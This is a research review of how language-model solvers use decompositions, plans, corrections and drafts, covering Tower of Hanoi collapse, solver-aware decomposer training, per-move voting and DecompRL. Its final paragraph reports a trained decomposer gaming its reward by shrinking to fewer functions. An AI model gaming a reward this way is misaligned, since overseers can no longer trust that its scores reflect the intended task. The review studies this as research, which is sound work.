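A harder test gives the model a general method and leaves it to work out the individual steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

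The standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is recursive. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Shojaee and colleagues added this algorithm to the prompt and told reasoning models that they could use it as a scratchpad. They expected an improvement, because following a method should take less computation than finding one. But accuracy still collapsed at roughly eight disks, about the same number as before, and they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

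But the models may already have known the algorithm. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they were usually right, although he ran only a few trials. Giving a solver a plan it would have found anyway adds almost nothing. If they did know the algorithm, the earlier result shows that the models struggled to carry out a familiar plan, but not whether they could have used a new one.

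Shojaee's team replied with a second, less well-known puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the right moves. Neither puzzle therefore tested a plan that was both new to the model and specific enough to follow.

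### Did the models just stop writing?

Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, so the models failed well before they reached the limit. But one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", which an automatic grader would count as a failure to solve the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made illegal or wrong moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. This is stronger evidence than the total score, because a model that simply stops early omits moves rather than making wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, and slightly earlier, when it always picked its most probable next token, so random variation in word choice was not the main cause either.

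Compounding errors explain only part of the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly all puzzles with five disks. If it solved 95 percent of them and was equally accurate per move with eight disks, it should have solved about 66 percent of those puzzles too. It solved almost none, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. The model had ten attempts at each puzzle size and still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers are not the whole problem. However, it had to work out from each new position where it was in the solution, which may be harder than continuing a list it has already begun. When two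 copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

On balance, the Hanoi results support the idea that models are limited in their ability to carry out plans. They provide little evidence about weak solvers, because all these models were among the strongest available in early 2025.

### Corrections that a small model could not use

A solver can also get help after it makes a mistake. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models plan tasks for a household robot. A program called the "tutor" checked each plan against formal safety rules. If a plan was unsafe, the program returned the reason, for example that a metal pot in a running microwave can cause sparks, and the model tried again.

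| Planner | Tasks completed without the tutor | With the tutor | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 32.0% | 47.6% | +15.6 |
| The study's stronger main planner | 59.1% | 77.3% | +18.2 |

Qwen-7B, the smallest planner, completed no tasks even with the tutor's corrections. The stronger planner gained slightly more than Qwen-72B, both in points and in log-odds (0.86 compared with 0.66). The capacity hypothesis predicts this order.

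A score of zero does not show why Qwen-7B failed, though. It may have misunderstood the corrections or been unable to write a workable plan. The tutor explains what is unsafe but does not supply a correct plan, so a planner needs considerable ability to benefit. Giving Qwen-7B a complete, safe plan to carry out would distinguish between these explanations.

The main planner also did better when the help identified what was wrong. When the program only rejected unsafe plans without explaining why, the planner completed 63.4 percent of tasks, 14 points fewer than with explanations. It completed 67.0 percent when it reasoned step by step with all the safety rules in its prompt, and 76.8 percent when it was given a diagnosis of the specific problem instead. Even a fairly capable model can fail to use correct information when it has to find the relevant part itself.

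### When coordination costs more than it saves

In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of teamwork in a simulated household where agents find objects and put them in the right places. In one arrangement, a leader collects reports from the other agents and tells each what to do. The team shares a fixed number of steps, so each agent in a larger team gets fewer.

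Teams of Qwen3-VL agents with 8 billion parameters did best with two members and got worse with three, while teams of the 32-billion-parameter version still improved with a third. This suggests that a weaker model can handle less coordination. But the leader used the same model as the workers, so the smaller model's teams also had a weaker decomposer. The result doesn't show whether the leader gave poor instructions or the workers failed to follow them.

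On the same benchmark, however, most models did better in pairs than alone when they used simple message-sharing and had no leader. The weak and middling models improved most, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that they had more room to improve. The InternVL3.5 models were an exception. They did well alone but worse with a partner, so doing a task and doing it with others are partly separate abilities.

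The kind of instruction may matter too. When agents could roam the whole home, teams succeeded 12 percentage points more often in runs where one agent asked another for a concrete action, such as picking up an object. The difference was only 2 points for broad assignments, such as responsibility for a room. When each agent could enter only some of the rooms, the success rate was 13 points higher in runs with concrete requests and 12 points lower in runs with broad assignments. These are correlations across all the models, and stronger models may simply give more concrete instructions. But if the instructions themselves affect success, a solver that fails with vague subquestions might succeed with specific ones.

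### Weak models that did use good help

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general inability. In its experiments, one model wrote an answer and another was asked to review and improve it. In half of them, a strong model wrote the draft and a weak one reviewed it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed drafts from GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o-mini reviewed drafts from Gemini 3 Flash. The tests were multiple-choice questions from GPQA and HLE, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

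| Test | Weak reviewer | Reviewer alone | With strong draft | Gain in points | Draft's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.6 | 72.2 | +9.6 | 77.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 34.3 | 57.6 | **+23.2** | 89.9 |
| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 16.4 | +2.2 | 18.0 |
| HLE | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 22.0 | **+10.9** | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52.2 | 64.6 | +12.4 | 59.5 |
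| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini | 28.2 | 51.6 | **+23.4** | 43.7 |

Every weak reviewer scored higher with a strong draft than alone. Ning and colleagues also gave the reviewers a meaningless draft in the same format, to check that the gain came from the draft's content. Reviewers scored higher with the real draft in all six cases, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one, Flash-Lite on HLE.

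On the multiple-choice tests, however, the reviewers would have scored higher by copying the draft. Dividing their actual gain by the gain from copying gives a rough measure of u, the fraction of the available benefit that a solver uses. On GPQA, copying would have raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 34.3 to 89.9 percent, but reviewing raised it only to 57.6 percent, so u was 42 percent. For Flash-Lite, u was 66 percent. On HLE, u was 36 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 59 percent for Flash-Lite.

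GPT-4o-mini was the weaker reviewer on every test, and it used a smaller share of the available benefit on both multiple-choice tests. It still gained more points because the drafts it received were so much better than its own answers. A weak solver can therefore gain more while using the help less fully. This would reconcile Wu, Bai and colleagues' finding with their explanation only if better subquestions also offer weak solvers a larger benefit. The comparison is also imperfect because the two reviewers received drafts from different models.

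Using a draft also differs from using subquestions because the draft already contains an answer. If that answer is right, the reviewer only has to recognize it. GPT-4o-mini still gave a wrong answer to at least 64 of the 178 GPQA questions that its drafts had answered correctly. The prompt asked reviewers to identify errors, which may have encouraged them to change correct answers.

On the programming problems, the weak reviewers scored higher than the drafts they received. Part of this gain probably came from fixing mistakes, because the strong models had not been at their best when they wrote the drafts. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 43.1 to 86.0 percent when it reviewed an empty program template instead of answering directly. Ning's team suggests that the template prompts a model to produce a complete program that handles input and output properly. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing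 from the same kind of template, scoring 26.5 percent with it and 28.2 without. A solver can therefore benefit from a worked answer but not from a bare structure it has to fill in, and a list of subquestions lies somewhere between the two.

### Fixed limits and missing training

Some of these failures disappear with different training or prompting, so they don't come from a model's size alone. In another version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked only for the final total. Without writing out their steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add more than 100, and GPT-5 could add 2,176.

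Part of that difference comes from writing out intermediate steps, since ordinary models also did much better with chain of thought. However, the extra computation had to be sequential. A vote among several short answers from a Gemma model did not perform as well as chain of thought that used the same number of tokens.

Training can also fix problems with format. Wu, Bai and colleagues' student solver improved greatly on DROP once they stopped training it to write out answers to the subquestions. In *MECoBench*, InternVL3.5's trouble working with partners probably also comes from its training, because other models that performed about as well alone could cooperate.

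Size still matters after reasoning training. When Sinha's team gave models ten words per turn and let them reason first, the larger ones lasted longer. Qwen-7B's failure with the tutor is harder to classify, because the tutor's corrections came only through the prompt, and the model had no training in using them. One test would be to train a small solver to carry out lists of subquestions on some tasks and then try it on others. If it completed more lists without getting better at single subquestions, it would have learned a skill it previously lacked.

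## Can a decomposition be fitted to a weak solver?

Training a solver to follow subquestions can make them more useful, but so can changing the subquestions and leaving the solver as it is. If a weak solver fails with one sensible list of subquestions and succeeds with another, it failed partly because the first list did not suit it.

Some lists are better for every solver, so a list that works well for one solver isn't necessarily matched to it. The clearest sign of a match is a reversal, where one solver does better with one list and a second solver does better with another. The Claude models in PEAR came close to a reversal. Upgrading the decomposer to Opus 4.1 lowered Sonnet 4's score but not Sonnet 3.7's, though the difference may be due to chance.

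### Training a decomposer on its solver's success

*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* trains a decomposer to suit a particular solver. In programming by example, a system gets a few inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. One task turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The decomposer proposes the next intermediate list as a subgoal, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and the solver writes the single operation that should produce it.

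Earlier systems trained the decomposer to copy the subgoals of a reference program. This training treats the wrong subgoal [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] as nearly correct because it matches the reference in three of five places. But no operation in the system's language can produce it, since the operation would have to turn the two 1s in the input into different values, 0 and −1.

Solver-aware training adds a signal from the solver:

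1. The solver learns to write the next operation of a reference program. Its weights are then frozen.
2. The decomposer writes two subgoals, one sampled at random from its predictions and one built from its most probable choices.
3. The solver receives each subgoal in turn. The reward R is higher the more probability the solver gives to the correct operation. (Formally, R is the negative cross-entropy.)
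4. The advantage A is the sampled subgoal's reward minus the other's.
5. If A is positive, an update makes the sampled subgoal more probable in future. If A is negative, the update makes it less probable.

Suppose the solver gives the correct operation a probability of 0.6 after the sampled subgoal and 0.3 after the other. The difference in log-probability, A, is ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 ≈ 0.69. The update minimizes −A ln π, where π is the probability the decomposer gives the sampled subgoal. Because A is positive, the update raises π.

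This reward depends on the reference operation but not on the reference subgoal. The decomposer also continues some of its earlier training in copying subgoals. Without that training, it began to produce degenerate subgoals, and the system solved fewer than 20 percent of test tasks.

The table compares the two kinds of training in two list-processing languages, with the same solver in each comparison. All figures are percentages.

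| Language | Decomposer's training | Subgoal matches the reference | Solver writes the correct operation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | Copying only | 79.2 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Deepcoder | Solver-aware | 31.7 | 87.2 | **73.6** |
| Lambdabeam | Copying only | 69.9 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| Lambdabeam | Solver-aware | 33.7 | 61.9 | **64.9** |

The decomposer whose subgoals matched the reference more often helped the solver less. The solver-aware decomposer also did better on programs longer than any it was trained on, solving 40.7 percent versus 33.3 percent on Deepcoder and 32.5 percent versus 28.5 percent on Lambdabeam.

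The reference subgoals were still useful. When the system received them at test time, it solved 94.7 percent of the Deepcoder tasks and 89.6 percent of the Lambdabeam tasks, far more than with either decomposer. The two decomposers differed in how much harm their mismatched subgoals did. On Deepcoder, the solver wrote the correct operation in at least 55 percent of steps despite a solver-aware subgoal that did not match the reference. Such a subgoal works as a hint, and another solver might not respond to it in the same way.

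Some evidence suggests that the reference subgoals did not always suit this solver. After failing with them, the system used solver-aware subgoals to solve about 63 of 2,000 tasks on Deepcoder and 110 of 2,000 on Lambdabeam. Fewer than 2 percent of those solutions matched the reference program.

A string-processing language called Robustfill served as a control. Each step in it must produce the next stretch of the output text, which fixes the order of the parts and leaves the decomposer little to choose, so solver-aware training should make no difference. The solver scored the same with both decomposers, solving 94.1 percent of tasks, and 90.8 percent on longer programs. Scores this high left less room for a difference, but the result fits the view that the gains on lists came from choosing among several possible decompositions.

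The evidence from language models is weaker. With Llama-3.1-8B as both decomposer and solver, the system solved 69 of 200 tasks after 250 extra steps of solver-aware training, compared with 61 after the same amount of copying. The solver-aware system solved 13 tasks that the other missed, and missed 5 that the other solved. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

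These experiments show that a fixed solver can improve when its decomposer learns from the solver's successes. Each decomposer worked only with the solver it had trained on, so the experiments could not show a reversal, and they did not compare weak solvers with strong ones. Juneja and colleagues had used a related reward in DaSLaM, which credited the decomposer when its solver reached the right answer.

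### Did a simpler planner suit a small coding model?

In the coding study by Thangarajah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans helped the solver 1.8 to 3.6 points more than those of the more capable Opus 4.5, possibly because Sonnet's plans happened to suit the solver better. The gap was 3.6 points when Opus did all the planning, and 1.8 points when the coding tool, Claude Code, could pass some of the planning to other models.

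They offer two explanations. Opus's plans may leave out reasoning steps that a 30-billion-parameter solver cannot reliably fill in, while Sonnet's may spell out more of them. Alternatively, Sonnet's style may fit Claude Code better, because people mostly use that tool with models of Sonnet's class. If the first explanation is right, a stronger solver should do at least as well with Opus's plans as with Sonnet's. If the second is right, the gap should shrink in a different tool, even with the same solver.

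A third possibility is that Sonnet's lead of 9 to 18 problems out of 500 is due to chance. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so even the larger gap, 3.6 points, is little more than one standard error.

Thangarajah and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, training the solver to work with plans. They used 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7, each containing a plan followed by its execution. They trained one version of the solver on the plans alone and another on both the plans and their execution.

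| Solver | Without a plan | With its own plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8 | 48.2 | +5.4 |
| Trained on plans only | 53.8 | 53.2 | −0.6 |
| Trained on plans and execution | 52.8 | 55.8 | +3.0 |

They conclude that only the last version learned to use a plan productively. But the untrained solver gained more from its own plan than either trained version did, so it could evidently use one already. Training raised the scores without a plan by 10 or 11 points, and some of that gain may come from exposure to successful repairs. They did not train a version on execution alone, which would have helped separate these effects.

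### Rewarding plans that help an expert and a novice

A decomposer fitted to one solver may not suit another. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with two solvers at once, a novice (Llama-3.1-8B) and an expert (the same model with extra training on the tasks). The tasks were household chores, online shopping and simulated science experiments.

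The planner first learned from plans by a larger model, after a filter removed any plan that lowered either solver's score. Reinforcement learning followed. Each solver attempted every training task with and without the planner's plan. If the plan did not raise a solver's score, it earned nothing from that solver. If it did, it earned

(1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where n is the number of steps the solver took without the plan, m is the number with it, and α is 0.2. The reward for the plan is the sum over both solvers, plus a small bonus for correct format. For example, if the novice fails after 20 steps without the plan and succeeds in 18 with it, the plan earns 1.2² = 1.44. If the expert succeeds either way, it adds nothing.

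Measuring the improvement rather than the final score avoids rewarding a poor plan when a capable solver succeeds despite it. It also gives the novice more influence, since a solver that often fails has more room to improve. On the household tasks, the novice alone succeeded 23 to 28 percent of the time and the expert 85 to 89 percent.

Si and colleagues compared the new planner with an earlier one called MPO, so we can calculate both the gain from having a plan and the gain from a better decomposer. The scores are averages over five test sets.

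| Solver | No plan | MPO's plan | New planner's plan | Gain from having a plan | Gain from a better decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (novice) | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 | **+19.9** | +3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | +6.7 | +2.8 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B (expert) | 82.8 | 84.2 | 87.6 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 | +3.6 | +3.0 |

The weakest solver gained far more than the others from having a plan, but only about a point more from a better planner. Wu and colleagues' claim is about the gain from a better planner, so this experiment gives it little support.

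The planner had trained on the novice's successes, which could have inflated the novice's large gain from plans. Results for other solvers on the household tasks suggest that this was not the main reason for the gain. Plans removed about 39 percent of failures for both the novice and Qwen2.5-7B, which had no part in the training. The share was 35 percent for GPT-4.1, 50 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and 33 percent for GPT-5. The novice gained the most points mainly because it had failed most often. Qwen, despite its small size, succeeded on 73 percent of tasks without a plan and gained only 10 points with one.

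Replacing the reward with the novice's final score lowered GPT-4.1's result on the household tasks from 84.0 to 81.5 percent. That change removed the expert, the comparison with no plan and the bonus for speed at once, so it does not show how much the expert contributed.

### Decompositions for people

The solver can also be a person. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had language models divide a long, possibly faulty program into simpler pieces for people to repair. The researchers judged each division by its "assistive value", meaning how feasible and quick it made the repair.

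The team recorded people repairing programs that models had divided in different ways. It then gave a language model these records as examples for criticizing, revising and ranking new divisions. In 177 hours of trials, the method let non-experts solve 33.3 percent more problems and work 3.3 times as fast, which brought them level with unassisted experts. Experts might also improve with the same help, so this result does not show that non-experts gain more. The participants also started from a draft program, which is more help than a list of subquestions.

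### Splitting only where the solver fails

A simpler way to fit a decomposition to a solver is to split a task only after the solver fails at it. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) first gave the solver the whole task and told it to report whether it had succeeded. If it reported failure, a decomposer wrote a plan of about three to five subtasks. The system split a subtask further only if the solver failed at that too, up to a fixed depth.

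A solver asked to put a clean mug on a desk might fail at first because it cannot find a mug. The plan can then include "find a mug on the countertop" OR "find a mug in the cabinet", and the solver tries the second only if the first fails. Subtasks joined by AND must all succeed.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the success rates were as follows.

| Test | No separate plan | Fixed plan | Splitting as needed |
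|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 43.3 | 43.3 | 71.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 32.0 | 17.0 | 44.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting from recipes) | 19.0 | 27.0 | 52.0 |

Letting the solver simply retry the whole task gave only 47.8, 30.0 and 15.0 percent, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gains.

Splitting only after failures also keeps the system from spoiling answers that were already right. The term pb represents those losses in the earlier formula for the gain from dividing, (1 − p)f − pb, so without them the gain is (1 − p)f.

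This depends on the solver detecting its own failures and being able to try again. Prasad and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's reports of whether it had succeeded closely matched the true results. A weaker solver might report success when it had failed, and the system would then not split a task that needed splitting.

### One call for every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. Reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed on this puzzle at about eight disks, even with the algorithm in the prompt. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

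Their system makes a separate call to a model for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. A program passes the position to the next call. The solver therefore never has to keep track of a long list, which a weak solver may be unable to do.

Even an error rate of one in a thousand moves would ruin a solution of this length, so the system chooses each move by vote. It samples answers until one leads every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p and all errors give the same wrong move, which is the worst case for voting.

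Consider any sequence of votes that ends in a correct win. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now turn every correct vote into a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends in a wrong win and has probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every correct win has exactly one such mirror image, so correct wins as a whole are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as wrong ones. The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

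P(correct move) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the term ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ is (1/9)⁸, or about one in 43 million. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about e⁻⁰·⁰²⁴, or 98 percent. Without voting, a solver with 90 percent accuracy would probably fail within the first ten moves.

The next table shows the lead, k, needed for at least a 95 percent chance of a perfect solution. Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, because each vote increases the correct answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average.

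| Accuracy of one answer | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 80% | 13 | 22 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |

In theory, a solver that is right 60 percent of the time can be as reliable as a much better one if it is called about 70 times as often. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length before answering. With k = 3, it solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

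Small steps matter because voting requires several answers to match. If each answer contained 50 moves, each correct with probability 0.9, only about 0.5 percent of answers would be entirely right, and the system would need to generate a huge number of answers before one took the lead.

The result rests on three assumptions. One is that errors are independent, so a wrong first answer doesn't make a second answer more likely to be wrong. An early test supported this, as two runs over the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common. But in the full solution, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of answers. Meyerson and colleagues reduced repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or had the wrong format.

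The formula also requires p to be above one half at every step. (If wrong answers differ from one another, the correct answer only has to be the most common.) At p = 0.4, voting lowers the chance of choosing the correct answer to 23 percent with k = 3 and 4 percent with k = 8.

Finally, someone has to know how to split the task. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy, the step size and a compact way to describe the position. The result shows how much a modest solver can do with an almost ideal decomposition, but most practical tasks don't come with one.

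### When a solver keeps failing the same step

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. They again supplied a strategy and made one call per move. With 11 checkers of each colour, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14 to 76 percent. The rate was only 16 percent with 12 of each colour and zero with 13.

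The model was still almost always right on most moves. But at a few positions it was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so adding votes only made the wrong answer more likely to win. In these cases it usually chose a legal move but then copied the new position incorrectly, leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour.

Different models failed at largely different positions. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96 percent of puzzles with 16 checkers a side but none with 15. So a step that is small enough for one solver can be too hard for another, which is good evidence that decompositions need to fit the solver. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each checker its own label to prevent the copying errors, though they did not test this.

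They tried a slightly coarser decomposition instead. If the answers for a move disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The system then settles the disputed move by a vote among these longer answers. GPT-5.2, for instance, was right only half the time at its hardest position with 15 checkers a side, but always got the same move right when it started two moves earlier.

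This method raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers from zero to 76 percent. It used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. The finest possible split was not the best for these solvers because it removed context they could use to correct themselves.

### Combining parts that a solver rarely gets right

Voting fails when a solver is usually wrong, but a reliable test of the finished answer can still identify a correct attempt. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle et al., 2026) applies this idea to competitive programming problems. A decomposer lists up to six functions and describes what each should do. The solver writes several versions of each function separately, and an ordinary program combines the versions and tests the results.

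Generating eight versions of each of six functions takes 48 calls to the solver and gives 8⁶ = 262,144 possible programs. Suppose the solver gets each function right 30 percent of the time, independently. The probability that a single program is right is then 0.3⁶, or 0.07 percent, while the probability that every function has at least one correct version among its eight is (1 − 0.7⁸)⁶, or 70 percent. The system tests only a sample of these programs, at most 4,096 for each decomposition.

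Decugis and colleagues began with two copies of the same model, a decomposer and a solver. They trained the decomposer with the solver fixed, then the solver with the decomposer fixed. Training both together was unstable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table compares the result with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning on whole programs. It gives the percentage of problems for which at least one program passed all the tests.

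| Tokens per problem | Whole programs (GRPO) | Divided programs (DecompRL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 29 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 25 |
| 50,000 | 38 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 44 |
| 500,000 | 44 | 48 |

Dividing the problem helped only with a large budget. On easy problems it did worse than the original model, which could already write the whole program at once. Decugis and colleagues call this loss a "format tax". Before training, writing separate functions lowered Qwen's single-attempt accuracy by 3 points. They suggest that models are unused to writing code this way, since only 65 percent of the solutions in one training set contained any functions.

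Training also led the decomposer to use fewer and fewer functions. If this continued, it would end with a single function and no decomposition. Decugis and colleagues see this as gaming the reward, and they slowed it by rewarding rare successes more. But using fewer separately written functions also makes it less likely that some will be incompatible, so a decomposer that learns what its solver does well may learn to divide problems less.
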